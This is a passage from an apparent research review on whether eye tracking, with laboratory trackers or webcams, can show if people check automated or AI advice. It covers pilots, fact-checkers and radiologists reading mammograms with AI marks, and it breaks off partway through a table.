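False memories like these are a serious problem for validation by recall. If an aid reports an engine fire, a pilot who never looks at the engine temperature may assume it was high and later report having seen a high reading. When there really is a fire, his answer will be right, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that he checked. Recall is therefore most informative when the aid is wrong, or when the researcher asks about a value that nobody could infer from the aid's output.

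The questions that Manzey and colleagues asked right after the final, wrong diagnosis met this condition. Eleven of the 88 students followed the diagnosis. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the flow of nitrogen was at its standard level, when it was much lower. The aid's diagnosis implied a standard flow, so they apparently remembered a reading that fit the diagnosis instead of the one they had seen.

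Only one of the five could report the contradictory readings, and he gave no clear reason for following the aid anyway. Among the 77 students who had rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings. At least in this task, inattention looks like a more common explanation than knowingly discounting the evidence. But five people are too few to estimate the proportions. Someone who notices a low nitrogen flow but dismisses it might also misremember it as normal a minute later.

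Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. This partly supports the view that more checking prevents errors. But the experimenters' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect, so the pilots who felt accountable may simply have been more careful in general.

### Predicting omission errors and commission errors

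Wrong advice often directs people to the relevant evidence, but when an aid reports nothing, they have to look for it unprompted. Missing fixations should therefore predict omission errors better than commission errors.

Both kinds of error can be common in the same task. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students steered a simulated aircraft while responding to 100 events. Half had an aid that announced the events but failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 among students without it. They also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew that their instruments were always accurate. They estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, below the true 94%, so blind faith in it doesn't explain the errors.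 Skitka did not track the students' eyes, so the results can't show how many of the errors they made after looking at the instruments.

There is some direct evidence that gaze predicts omission errors. In one experiment that Sarter summarises, the two pilots in each of six crews had airspeed readings that slowly drifted apart without any alarm. Pilots who spent more time checking the other pilot's display discovered the discrepancy sooner. But some of them may have begun checking because they already suspected a problem.

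Where people need to look also depends on the problem. In *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues found that pilots who handled the challenges in their simulated flights looked more at the areas with the most relevant information. Those areas were on the main flight display for some challenges and the navigation display for others. So a high share of dwell time on one display could accompany success in one challenge and failure in another.

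The table below compares the size of these relationships across tasks. The errors made by the drivers and by the pilots in the mode experiment were close to omission errors, since no alarm prompted them to act.

| Type of error | Task | Sign of poor checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Watching automated engine gauges | Long gaps between looks | Correlation with detections of −0.57 |
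| Omission | Supervising a self-driving car | Looking away in the last five seconds | 6 of 16 who crashed, 3 of 44 who didn't |
| Omission | Monitoring the autopilot's mode | No look at the label | 7 of 16 who didn't act, presumably none of 4 who did |
| Commission | Checking facts with AI advice | Many gaze measures combined | AUC of 0.46 to 0.61 |
| Commission | Diagnosing life-support faults | Necessary readings left unopened | 13 of 29 who followed wrong advice, over two experiments |

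As expected, the correlation for the gauges is much stronger than anything in the fact-checking task. But in the three rows that count individual people, people had failed to look in only 38%, 44% and 45% of the errors. Most people who made an error had looked, or at least opened the readings, and this was at least as common for omission errors as for commission errors. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, the life-support experiments recorded clicks instead of eye movements, and "looking at the road" is a very broad category. A fairer test would plant both kinds of error in one task, as Skitka did, and track people's eyes.

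It is much easier to predict what someone will choose. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) reports 68% accuracy in predicting which of two AI-generated images a person would prefer, where guessing would give about 50%. About a second before answering, participants shifted their gaze towards the image they chose. But that task had no wrong choices. When someone uses an automated aid, predicting that they will accept its advice amounts to predicting an error only if the advice is wrong.

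*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment without eye tracking, found that giving people more detailed AI advice with explanations raised the share of correct advice they accepted from 68% to 77%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they rejected from 44% to 35%. People became more willing to agree with the AI, but no better at telling right advice from wrong. A gaze measure that tracked agreement would be associated with fewer mistakes when the AI was right and more when it was wrong. Because the AI was right about three-quarters of the time, the measure could appear to predict good decisions overall. Researchers should therefore report how well gaze predicts errors on wrong advice alone.

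### Why rare failures make individual scores unreliable

Reliable aids give researchers very few errors to work with. If an aid is wrong in 5% of 200 cases, each participant sees 10 failures. Let *m* be the share of failures that a person truly tends to miss and *k* the number of failures they see. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the observed share and the true one, is

SE = √[m(1 − m) / k]

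For someone who tends to miss half of the failures, the standard error of the miss rate over 10 failures is √(0.25 / 10), or about 0.16. A person who misses 5 out of 10 could plausibly have a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. A rate near one half is realistic, since people in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* followed 56 to 65% of the wrong advice.

If two people have true miss rates of 0.4 and 0.6, the more careful one will still miss at least as many of the 10 failures as the other about one time in four. In those cases, a gaze measure that ranked them correctly would seem wrong.

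This noise also limits the correlation that a study can find. Suppose true miss rates average 0.5 and vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.15. The variance between people is 0.15², or 0.0225, and the 10-failure sample adds about 0.0228 of noise, so only about half of the variation in observed miss rates reflects real differences between people. Even a gaze measure that matched true miss rates perfectly would correlate at only about 0.7 with the observed rates, the square root of one half. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.35.

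Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 100 failures, or 2,000 cases at the same error rate. Making the aid wrong in a quarter of the 200 cases would reduce it to 0.07, but participants would probably notice and check more, so the result would no longer apply to a reliable aid. Researchers can instead plant a single error for each of 200 people, so that no one has become suspicious because of an earlier error. This gives a fairly precise miss rate for the group, with a standard error below 0.04, and can show whether people who look less are more likely to be misled. However, one failure per person is too little evidence to judge whether any individual is careless.

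Rare errors can also make a classifier look better than it is. If an aid fails in 10 of 200 cases and a person follows it in 5 of those failures, only 5 of the 200 cases end in a commission error. Always predicting the most common outcome, here no error, would be right 97.5% of the time. In the fact-checking task, this strategy did about as well as most of the algorithms. A classifier that flags 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 20% of the other cases would produce 43 flags, of which 4 would be correct.

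### Why a classifier needs testing on new people

People have stable looking habits, such as making long or short fixations, and a small calibration error can shift all of one person's recorded gaze in the same direction. A classifier can use these patterns to recognise individuals. If trials from the same person are in both the training and test data, it can then predict that person's usual result without detecting whether they checked.

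Suppose 20 people each see 10 failures, and ten of them miss 8 while the other ten miss 2. A classifier that identifies each person and always predicts their more common result will be right 80% of the time. Its accuracy falls to about 50%, the same as guessing, for a new person because it has no past results for them.

Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping all of a person's trials out of the training data, testing the classifier on that person, and repeating this for everyone. They also have to choose the gaze measures and settings without using data from the people held out for testing. Sun and colleagues tested their fact-checking algorithms on new people, so their low scores are more informative than a high score would be if each person's trials had been split between training and testing. A designer who plans to train a separate classifier for each user can reasonably test it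 on that user's later sessions, but the classifier should at least do better than a guess based on the user's past miss rate.

When every participant sees the same three planted false mode labels, a classifier may learn how people look at those particular labels, so researchers should also test it on failures that were not in the training data.

Even high accuracy on new people is weak evidence that gaze predicts errors if the classifier predicts something easier. PsyPost's *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots* describes a classifier that identified which member of a two-person crew was flying and which was monitoring with 97% accuracy. It relied mostly on how long and how often each person looked at the tracking task. The two roles require people to look at different things, whereas a pilot who understands a mode label may move their eyes the same way as one who merely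 glances at it.

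## Whether trackers and webcams can tell what a person looked at

All three views of gaze depend on the tracker having recorded each look in the right place, which it may not have done on a small or crowded display. The autopilot's mode labels, for example, are small and close to other readings. If the tracker was off by a centimetre, some of the pilots who seemed to look at a false label without noticing that it was false may have been reading something next to it.

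### Accuracy, precision, data loss and drift

Accuracy is how close the recorded gaze lies to the true gaze. Researchers measure it by having a person look at a target in a known position and computing the distance from the target to the average recorded position. This distance is the error, so a smaller figure means higher accuracy. The method works only if the person really looks at the target. Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues (2026) note in *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7* that newcomers may need a few practice runs because they look away too soon or get distracted.

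Precision is how little repeated recordings of the same gaze scatter. Two common measures are

STD = √{mean of [(x − x̄)² + (y − ȳ)²]}

RMS-S2S = √{mean of [(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)² + (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²]}

where *x* and *y* are the recorded positions during one fixation, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. STD, the standard deviation, shows how widely the samples spread. RMS-S2S, the root mean square from sample to sample, shows how far each sample lies from the one before. If the recorded gaze creeps steadily across 1 degree in 50 steps, RMS-S2S is only 0.02 degrees but STD is about 0.29. If it jumps back and forth between two points 0.2 degrees apart, RMS-S2S is 0.2 and STD is 0.1. Software that smooths the signal lowers RMS-S2S without bringing the recorded gaze any closer to the true gaze.

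Poor precision mainly makes fixations harder to find. Accuracy matters more for deciding which area a fixation belongs to, because a fixation's position is the average of many samples, and averaging removes much of the scatter but not a constant offset.

Data loss is the share of expected samples that the tracker fails to deliver, for example because the person blinks or looks away. Blinks alone can cause a loss of up to about 10%. Counting only the samples that the tracker marks as invalid can understate the loss. Nyström and colleagues give the example of a tracker that should record 100 samples in a second but delivers 90, all of them valid. The share of invalid samples is zero, although a tenth of the recording is missing.

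Drift is a change in accuracy during the session, which can happen when people shift in their seats or tracking glasses slip down the nose. *A new comprehensive eye-tracking test battery* (2019) compared the EyeLink 1000, a widely used laboratory tracker, with a pair of tracking glasses from Pupil Labs. Accuracy declined slightly over time with the EyeLink but strongly with the glasses.

A change in pupil size can also shift the recorded gaze while the eye stays still, sometimes by several degrees. Pupils tend to be wider when a person looks at a dark X-ray than at a white panel of text, so the error would differ between the two areas and wouldn't average out. Nyström and colleagues advise calibrating in the same light as the task, but no single calibration background matches both the X-ray and the panel.

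### Advertised and measured accuracy

*What to expect from your remote eye-tracker when participants are unrestrained* (Niehorster, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2017) lists manufacturers' figures for five trackers that stand in front of the user, with advertised errors from 0.4 to 1 degree. According to the fine print for one of them, the Tobii TX300, the company tested people in a chin rest, in constant light and immediately after calibration, and left out anyone with glasses, contact lenses or droopy eyelids. To measure precision, it used an artificial eye instead of a person. Pupil Labs says on its website that accuracy figures usually come from the moments after calibration, when accuracy is best.

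The advertised accuracy figures are roughly right for cooperative people who sit still. *No Effects of Auditory and Visual White Noise on Oculomotor Control* (2024) measured an error of about 0.6 degrees in children with and without ADHD. The groups didn't differ in accuracy or precision but did differ in data loss, which can bias comparisons of how long each group looked at something.

The figures are much less reliable when people move. In the 2017 tests, seven volunteers turned away from the screen and back, tilted their heads as far as they could, and covered one eye at a time. The EyeLink and the low-cost EyeTribe had large problems, and the two Tobii trackers reported positions for both eyes when only one was visible. The poses were deliberately extreme, but a doctor makes similar movements when she turns to a second monitor or rests her cheek on her hand.

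Tracking glasses usually have larger errors even without such movements. Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues describe an experiment on eye contact in which the errors were between 1.7 and 3.4 degrees. The partner's eyes and mouth were less than 3 degrees apart, so the experimenters counted looks at the whole face instead of separating looks at the eyes from looks at the mouth.

Researchers therefore need to measure accuracy in their own recordings, preferably at the end of the session as well as at the start. Dunn, Alexander and colleagues (2023), in *Minimal reporting guideline for research involving eye tracking (2023 edition)*, ask for measured values instead of those on the specification sheet. Holmqvist, Örbom and colleagues (2024), in *Retraction Note*, withdrew an earlier guideline that shares many authors with the 2023 one, because several of its statements relied on two references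 by Holmqvist that they should not have used. Some of its advice may still be right, but its figures need support from other sources.

Reporting is still poor in eye-tracking research on AI. Of the 23 studies that *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* reviewed, 13 gave no information about checking accuracy or drift after calibration. Only five described their rules for excluding people or trials in enough detail for another researcher to reproduce them fully. Readers of the other 18 can't tell whether the researchers dropped recordings because the tracking was bad or because the results were inconvenient.

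### From degrees to lines of text

At 60 centimetres from the screen, 1 degree of visual angle covers about 1.05 centimetres. Even a good laboratory tracker has an error of half a degree, so it can place a fixation on the line above or below the one the person is reading.

Suppose a person looks at the exact centre of a square area 2 degrees wide. Let the horizontal and vertical errors be independent and normally distributed, each with standard deviation σ. The recorded point falls inside the square if both errors are smaller than 1 degree, which has the probability

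P = [2Φ(1/σ) − 1]²

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The results fall quickly as the error grows:

| Standard deviation of the error on each axis | Recorded points inside the square |
|---|---|
| 0.5° | 91% |
| 1° | 47% |
| 2° | 15% |

Real errors are less evenly spread, because much of one person's error is the same from one fixation to the next. If the tracker places everything 1.2 degrees too far left for one doctor, it will miss nearly all her looks at the centre of the square, but it will miss almost none of a colleague's if his offset is 0.2 degrees. An average over many people can still be useful, but a statement about what that one doctor looked at would be wrong.

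Researchers disagree about how large an area must be for a tracker to reliably capture fixations on it. Orquin and Holmqvist calculated that even with the EyeLink 1000, an area needs a diameter of at least 3.2 degrees to capture 80% of the fixations on it. Hooge and colleagues consider this too pessimistic because the calculation assumes that fixations are spread evenly over the area, whereas people tend to look near the middle of an object. It also uses the scatter of single samples in place of the scatter of whole fixations.

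The first objection makes a large difference. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, the 2-degree square captures 91% of fixations at its centre but only about 64% of fixations spread evenly over it. People do look near the middle of a face or a dial, but a paragraph or the base of a lung has no obvious middle. The lower figure may therefore be closer to the truth for much of the raw data that users of an AI need to check.

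### Drawing areas of interest on a crowded screen

A larger area of interest captures more of the fixations on its object, but also more fixations on other things. Orquin, Ashby and Clarke (2016), in *Areas of Interest as a Signal Detection Problem in Behavioral Eye-Tracking Research*, treat this as a problem of signal detection, the theory of how to tell a signal from noise. A fixation inside the area is a true positive if the person was looking at the object and a false positive if they were looking at something else.

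Suppose the centre of an AI's label is 3 degrees to the right of the centre of the lung nodule it describes, and the tracker's horizontal error has a standard deviation of 1 degree. For simplicity, suppose also that there is no vertical error and that the doctor always looks at the centre of either the label or the nodule. She makes nine fixations on the label for every one on the nodule.

| How far the nodule's area extends to each side | Looks at the nodule that it captures | Looks at the label that it captures | Share of its fixations that were really on the label |
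|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 68% | 2% | 23% |
| 1.5° | 87% | 7% | 41% |
| 2° | 95% | 16% | 60% |

With the widest area, most of the fixations counted as looks at the nodule were really on the label. These errors matter most for whatever people look at the least. If a doctor relies heavily on the AI, she will look least at the raw data, so the tracker will make her appear more careful than she is.

Orquin and colleagues reanalysed four published studies and ran a fifth. The analyses worked best with no margin around each object when they expected fixations on neighbouring objects to overlap, while margins of more than 0.5 degrees worked better when they expected no overlap. Many of the researchers they surveyed reported testing several margin sizes. Publishing only the size that gives the clearest effect makes a chance finding more likely.

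The best size for an area of interest also depends on how accurate the tracker is. Vehlen, Standard and Domes (2022), in *How to choose the size of facial areas of interest*, simulated looks at faces and found that accuracy and area size both strongly affected how many looks were misclassified, and that the effect of one depended on the other. At NASA, Latorella, Lynn and colleagues (2013), in *A Signal Detection Theory Approach to Evaluating Oculometer Data Quality*, argued that experimenters often care less about the tracker's error in degrees than about whether it reliably identifies the right area. Experimenters could test this by asking people to look at each instrument in turn and counting how often the software names the correct one.

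Leaving space between areas when designing the display is easier than separating the fixations afterwards. Hooge and colleagues recommend a margin at least as large as the tracker's error. If the error is 0.5 degrees and each of two panels has its own margin, the panels need to be at least 1 degree apart, or about a centimetre. Fixations outside every area are labelled "none". If the researcher needs results for both the whole X-ray and the lung base within it, two separate analyses are safer than one with overlapping areas.

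In text, words are too close together for margins at the sides, so researchers can only increase the line spacing and extend each line's area up and down. A study of which sentence in an AI's explanation people read should use much wider line spacing than a normal interface, although people may then read the text differently.

**Overlays** are harder still, because when an AI draws a box around a nodule, even a more accurate tracker can't distinguish looks at the box from looks at the nodule. One solution is to let users switch the box off and record when they do, since any fixation on the nodule while the box is hidden is on the unmarked image. Another is to show some people the same image without the box and compare how long each group looks at that spot. This shows how the box changes viewing time on average, but not whether a particular person examined the nodule.

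When content moves, the areas used to match gaze to it must move too. On a page that scrolls, the software can add the distance scrolled to the vertical gaze position to convert it from a position on the screen to a position on the page. The scrolling and gaze records must then be closely synchronized. If a person scrolls at 20 centimetres a second and the gaze data are 100 milliseconds late, the calculated position is off by 2 centimetres, or about four lines. An answer that appears word by word causes a similar problem, because a new line can push down everything below it without the user scrolling.

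*A toolkit for wide-screen dynamic area of interest measurements* matches each gaze sample to the video frame on the screen at that moment and checks whether the sample falls inside the box around an object. The paper recommends adding a margin of 1 to 1.5 degrees around each box, and more when accuracy is low.

### How misassigned fixations create false transitions

Assigning one fixation to the wrong area can add two gaze transitions. Suppose a doctor makes ten fixations on the AI's advice and then ten on the X-ray, moving between them once. If the software mistakenly assigns her fifth fixation to the X-ray, it records her moving to the X-ray, back to the advice and to the X-ray again.

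If the software misassigns each fixation independently with probability *e*, two successive fixations on the same area will appear to be on different areas with probability

2e(1 − e)

A real move between the areas still appears as a move with probability e² + (1 − e)², which covers the cases where both fixations are right or both are wrong. The average number of recorded transitions is then as follows:

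| Misassigned fixations | Ten on the advice, then ten on the X-ray (1 true transition) | Alternating every time (19 true transitions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3 | 18.6 |
| 5% | 2.6 | 17.2 |
| 10% | 4.1 | 15.6 |

With a 10% error rate, a doctor who moved her eyes once appears to have cross-checked four times. Dwell share can't be used to detect this error, because it stays at about 50% in every row if the fixations are equally long. The recording also misses some transitions by someone who really does alternate, so the two kinds of reader look more alike than they are.

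A constant offset can create an even more convincing false pattern. Suppose a doctor is reading an AI's text directly to the right of an X-ray, and the tracker records everything 1 degree too far left. Each time she starts a new line, the tracker may record her first fixation as being on the X-ray. Eight lines of text could then produce eight evenly spaced apparent looks at the X-ray, as if she had checked every statement against it. A gap of 2 centimetres between the text and the X-ray would prevent this.

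False fixations also undermine the inference that a person who never looked at the raw data can't have checked its fine detail. Suppose someone makes 20 fixations, all on the advice. If the tracker has a 2% chance of wrongly placing each one on the raw data, the chance of at least one false look is 33%. If it has a 10% chance, that rises to 88%, and the tracker would rarely identify the people who didn't look.

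### How webcam tracking works

An ordinary webcam has no infrared lamps, so software has no controlled reflection on the cornea to compare with the pupil and must estimate gaze from the appearance of the eyes or face. *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?* (Belopolsky and Perdreau, 2026) reports that the eyes take up only a small part of an image that may be just 640 by 480 pixels. The camera also adjusts the brightness automatically and compresses the picture, and the browser may deliver the frames at uneven intervals.

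The most widely used program is WebGazer, which Papoutsaki and colleagues introduced in 2016. It finds the eyes in each frame, turns their image into a list of numbers **f** and predicts the horizontal screen position as a weighted sum of those numbers. A second sum gives the vertical position. WebGazer chooses the weights **w** by ridge regression, which in its basic form minimises

Σ (xᵢ − **w** · **f**ᵢ)² + λ‖**w**‖²

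over examples in which the true position *xᵢ* is known. The first part is the prediction error. The second part, whose strength depends on λ, penalises large weights so that the program doesn't fit every accident of a few noisy images. The penalty also makes predictions cautious, which tends to pull them away from the edges of the screen.

WebGazer can calibrate from mouse clicks, without a separate procedure, because people usually look at what they click. This works poorly in studies of verification, because people click the buttons for accepting or rejecting advice far more often than they click on an X-ray, so the program gets few examples from the area that matters most. Researchers usually have participants click or look at a grid of dots first.

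Newer programs use neural networks trained on many faces. Chiasm, which Belopolsky and Perdreau's company sells, predicts gaze from a single webcam image and adjusts the result with a nine-point calibration.

Head movement is a problem for all of these programs because turning the head changes the image of the eyes even if the person keeps looking at the same place. A lamp on one side of the face or a reflection in glasses can also change the image. An experimenter in a laboratory would notice and recalibrate, but a participant at home has nobody there to do this.

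### How accurate webcams are

Early results with WebGazer were poor. Semmelmann and Weigelt tested webcam tracking in 2018. Estimates of WebGazer's error have generally been 4 to 5 degrees in the laboratory and larger online. At a viewing distance of 60 centimetres, an error of 4 to 5 degrees is about 4 to 5 centimetres on the screen.

Timing was also a problem. *Webcams can be used to study eye movements during reading* describes how Van Boxtel and colleagues compared people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. The webcam tracker, WebGazer, recorded about 14 samples a second, against about 430 for the laboratory tracker. It reproduced the overall differences between the groups, but the effects appeared 500 to 800 milliseconds later, long enough for about two fixations. With a similar delay in a study of AI advice, someone who looked at the X-ray only before the advice appeared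 would seem to have looked at it afterwards.

Yang and Krajbich showed in 2021 that much of the delay came from the software. *A web-based mouse-tracking task for early perceptual language processing* (2025) reports that a small change to WebGazer gave relatively good timing. Yang and Krajbich also calibrated thoroughly. Participants looked at each of 13 points for five seconds and did this three times, for a total of more than three minutes.

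Belopolsky and Perdreau's November 2026 study of Chiasm is the largest test so far of a webcam tracker under ordinary conditions. It included 505 people at home, mostly on laptops. They calibrated the tracker, looked at nine pulsating targets and then 13 still ones, played a three-minute shooting game that encouraged them to move their heads, and looked at the 13 still targets again. A separate group of 101 did the same with WebGazer.

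| When | Chiasm, average error | WebGazer, average error |
|---|---|---|
| Just after calibration | 2.4 cm | 4.5 cm |
| Still targets before the game | 3.2 cm | 5.6 cm |
| Still targets after the game | 3.8 cm | 6.2 cm |

The main error figure for Chiasm is 2.4 centimetres, or about 2.3 degrees. The last row of the table is a better guide to most experiments, because people use the tracker for more than a minute and move their heads. Some of the increase in error before the game probably came from participants looking away, since still targets hold attention less well than pulsating ones. X-rays are also still, so the same problem could arise when people examine them.

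WebGazer's gaze estimates varied less from one sample to the next, with an RMS-S2S of 0.8 centimetres against the other program's 1.3. Its error was about twice as large, however, so comparing the programs on RMS-S2S alone would favour the less accurate one. Belopolsky and Perdreau attribute WebGazer's lower variation to over-smoothed estimates.

Both authors own shares in the company, so an independent test would be welcome. But their results are more credible because they kept people who failed calibration in the main results, which makes the figures worse, and tested the rival program with the same procedure. They measured errors in position but not timing, so the results don't show whether Chiasm avoids the delays of early WebGazer studies.

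Other recent figures are similar or less informative. Belopolsky and Perdreau cite a company report from iMotions on 255 people, which gives an error of 2.1 degrees but few details of the method. They also describe a study by Saxena, Fink and Lange, where the best of three neural networks had an error of 2.4 degrees. That network could process only one frame a second, so the researchers had to run it on saved video. *WEBEYETRACK* (2025) describes a browser-based tracker that adapts to each user from a few examples, and illustrates how the tracker's estimates drift over a 20-minute session.

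### Which questions a webcam can answer

Suppose a laptop screen shows the AI's advice on one half and the raw data on the other, each in a panel 15 centimetres wide. If the errors in estimated gaze position are normal and independent on the two axes, the standard deviation on each axis is the average error divided by about 1.25. For fixations spread evenly across the panels, we can use that standard deviation to estimate roughly how often the software would assign a fixation to the wrong panel.

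| Tracker | Average error | Fixations assigned to the wrong panel | Chance of a false look at the raw data in 20 fixations on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tracker | 0.5 cm | 1% | 20% |
| Chiasm after the game | 3.8 cm | 8% | 81% |
| WebGazer after the game | 6.2 cm | 13% | 94% |

A webcam can therefore show whether one group spends more of its time looking at the raw data than another, though it will understate the difference. If one group really spends 20% of its time there and the other 40%, WebGazer would record about 28% and 43%. Comparisons of web and laboratory studies of language show the same pattern. People online always seem to look at the right object a little less consistently, and at the wrong ones a little more often, than people in the laboratory.

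The last column shows why a webcam can't establish that a particular person never looked at the raw data. The researcher could require at least a second of continuous gaze before counting a look, but this would remove many short glances that are often enough to check a reading, along with many false looks. In practice, the errors will cluster in some people, because a poor calibration affects the whole session.

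Belopolsky and Perdreau found that, with both programs, recorded gaze near the edges of the screen tended to shift towards the centre. When two panels meet in the middle, this shift brings recorded fixations closer to the boundary between them. Placing the panels at the outer edges and leaving the middle empty gives more room for error, but people then have to move their eyes further to check.

For a screen with this kind of layout, the answers to common questions are roughly these:

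| Question | Laboratory tracker | Webcam |
|---|---|---|
| Which group spends more time on the raw data? | Yes | Yes, if the panels are large |
| How often does a person move between advice and raw data? | Yes, if there is a gap | Only as a rough comparison between groups |
| Did this person ever look at the raw data? | Usually | No |
| Which paragraph of the explanation did they read? | Yes | No |
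| Did they look at one small nodule? | If nothing else is close | No |
| Which line of text did they read? | Only with wide spacing | No |

Gaze patterns can be useful even when the recorded positions are wrong. Hutt and colleagues used WebGazer to record people's eye movements as they read online, and features of those movements predicted mind wandering and comprehension errors. *Comparing effect latencies in the visual world paradigm* (2026) lists several other experiments in which webcams reproduced known effects in language research. Those experiments often show a few well-separated pictures and average over many trials, so their success doesn't carry over to a crowded medical display.

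Webcam studies of people checking AI advice still seem to be rare. *Sociotechnical imaginaries of autonomous vehicles* (2025) used a layout that such a study could adapt. Participants decided whether a self-driving car should save two pedestrians or two passengers by clicking one of two side-by-side pictures. Some did this in a laboratory with their heads in a chin rest, and others at home with a webcam. The task suits a webcam because each picture fills half the screen. But the car gave no advice for participants to check, so a study of reliance would have to replace the pictures with an AI's recommendation and the evidence for it.

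### What eye tracking costs

The price of a tracker is often a small part of its total cost. *Robust Camera-Based Eye-Tracking Method Allowing Head Movements* (2025) puts most professional trackers at over 1,000 dollars and some at tens of thousands, compared with less than 200 yuan, or about 28 dollars, for an ordinary camera. Nyström and colleagues describe a comparison in which trackers under 1,000 dollars lost more data than expensive ones but had similar accuracy. They also warn that a cheap tracker can cost more in the end, because someone may have to write the software to run the experiment and analyse the data.

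Webcams mainly save staff time. Belopolsky and Perdreau collected data from 606 people in 36 hours of active recording over 12 days. Testing that many people one at a time, at 14 minutes each, would take about 141 hours, not counting the time to greet and seat them.

Recordings from tracking glasses can take the most work to code. Hooge and colleagues cite a study that needed nine minutes of hand coding for each minute of recording. At that rate, a 20-minute session takes three hours to code, and sessions for 40 participants take 120 hours. Hand coding can also introduce bias. When a gaze point is equally far from a person and an object, coders are more likely to assign it to the person. Printed markers around the display let software do much of the coding, provided the display is flat and the markers are visible to the camera.

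Losing participants makes online studies more expensive. Saxena and colleagues included only 65 of 118 people in their analysis. At that rate, a researcher who needs 100 usable recordings has to recruit about 182 people. With Chiasm, 91% of participants met the calibration standard of 3 centimetres, so about 110 would be enough if nobody dropped out for other reasons. These figures leave out people who couldn't start at all, and Belopolsky and Perdreau did not admit anyone using a phone or tablet.

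The people who drop out may also differ from those who remain. Chiasm's average error after the game was 5.0 centimetres for people with glasses and 3.7 for those without, though only 42 of the 505 participants wore glasses. A strict accuracy limit would exclude a larger share of people with glasses than without. In a study of experienced doctors, many of whom need glasses to read, it could remove a large part of the group the researcher wanted to learn about.

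## Gaze of radiologists using computer detection marks

Software that marks suspicious spots on a medical image can point a radiologist to a tumour she would have overlooked. It can also lead her to search the unmarked parts less carefully, which is dangerous if the software has missed something. Eye tracking is fairly well suited to studying these effects, because the researcher only has to distinguish large regions, such as the area around a tumour and the rest of the breast.

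### Three ways to miss a tumour

In 1978 Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded clinicians' eye movements as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. They divided the misses into three types, which *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* explains. In a **search error**, the reader never fixates the nodule. In a **recognition error**, she fixates it briefly without seeming to notice it. In a **decision error**, she looks at it long enough to recognise it but decides it isn't worth reporting.

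A recording can't show directly whether a reader recognised a nodule, so the researchers inferred it from how long the reader looked. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, they classified a miss as a recognition error if the reader had looked within 2.8 degrees of the nodule for less than 600 milliseconds, and as a decision error if the reader had looked for longer. About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors. Readers had therefore looked at or near about 70% of the nodules they missed, which supports the view that looking doesn't guarantee processing.

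*From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, a review of errors in images with several abnormalities, points out that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single threshold, such as 600 milliseconds, may put misses in the wrong group. Later researchers have used other thresholds, including 1,000 milliseconds. A miss after an 800-millisecond look is a decision error under the 600-millisecond threshold but a recognition error under the 1,000-millisecond one. The 2.8-degree distance is almost 3 centimetres when the reader sits 60 centimetres from the screen, so some looks counted as being at the nodule may have been at a nearby rib.

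The share of each error type also depends on the type of image. According to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, decision errors were relatively rare when radiologists searched for lung cancer on CT scans. In a virtual flight through the colon, most misses were recognition errors and almost none were search errors. Marks may therefore help less in some tasks than in others, since directing readers' eyes to a tumour is of little use if they already look at it.

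### Early experiments with computer marks

In 2012, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe tested how marks from computer-aided detection (CAD) software affect search. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes how they compared each of two ways of presenting the marks with a condition without marks. People with the marks searched a smaller area than people without them. Klein and colleagues later found that marks improved performance, but people also moved their eyes less and finished sooner.

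Drew and colleagues did not test radiologists reading clinical cases. Radiologists' practised way of searching might protect them from neglecting unmarked areas. They also have experience of how often software is wrong.

### Screening mammograms with and without AI

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, *Radiology*, 2025) tested 12 Dutch breast-screening radiologists with 4 to 32 years of experience. Each read the same 150 mammograms without AI and then, at least 52 days later, with it. Half of the women had breast cancer. The AI marked suspicious regions and gave each a score from 1 to 100. Radiologists saw an overall risk category as soon as they opened a case, and could click a button to show the marks and scores.

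The radiologists rated how suspicious each mammogram looked and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. The AUC in the table measures how well these ratings separated women with cancer from women without it.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Cancers recalled | 81.7% | 87.2% | No |
| Women without cancer not recalled | 89.0% | 91.1% | No |
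| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | No |
| Share of breast area covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | Yes |
| Time on the region around the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | Yes |
| Time to first fixation on that region | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | No |

To compute coverage, the researchers drew a circle with a radius of 2.5 degrees around each fixation and measured how much of the breast lay inside the circles. Each circle has about six times the area the fovea covers, yet even without AI the circles covered only a ninth of the breast. The radiologists could rule out much of the rest with peripheral vision. Coverage also depends on the radius and on the size of the screen. Earlier experiments on CAD reported higher coverage, probably because they used smaller monitors.

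The region used to measure gaze on the cancer extended 3 degrees beyond the tumour's edge, so it included the AI's mark and probably the score. Radiologists may therefore have spent part of the extra second reading the score rather than examining the tumour.

Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, her doctoral thesis, gives more detail on the missed cancers. With AI, the number of misses fell from 165 to 115 out of 900 readings. Multiplying these totals by the reported shares gives roughly the following numbers of errors:

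| Type of error | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Search (no fixation on the region) | 21 | 10 |
| Recognition (up to 1,000 ms) | 50 | 24 |
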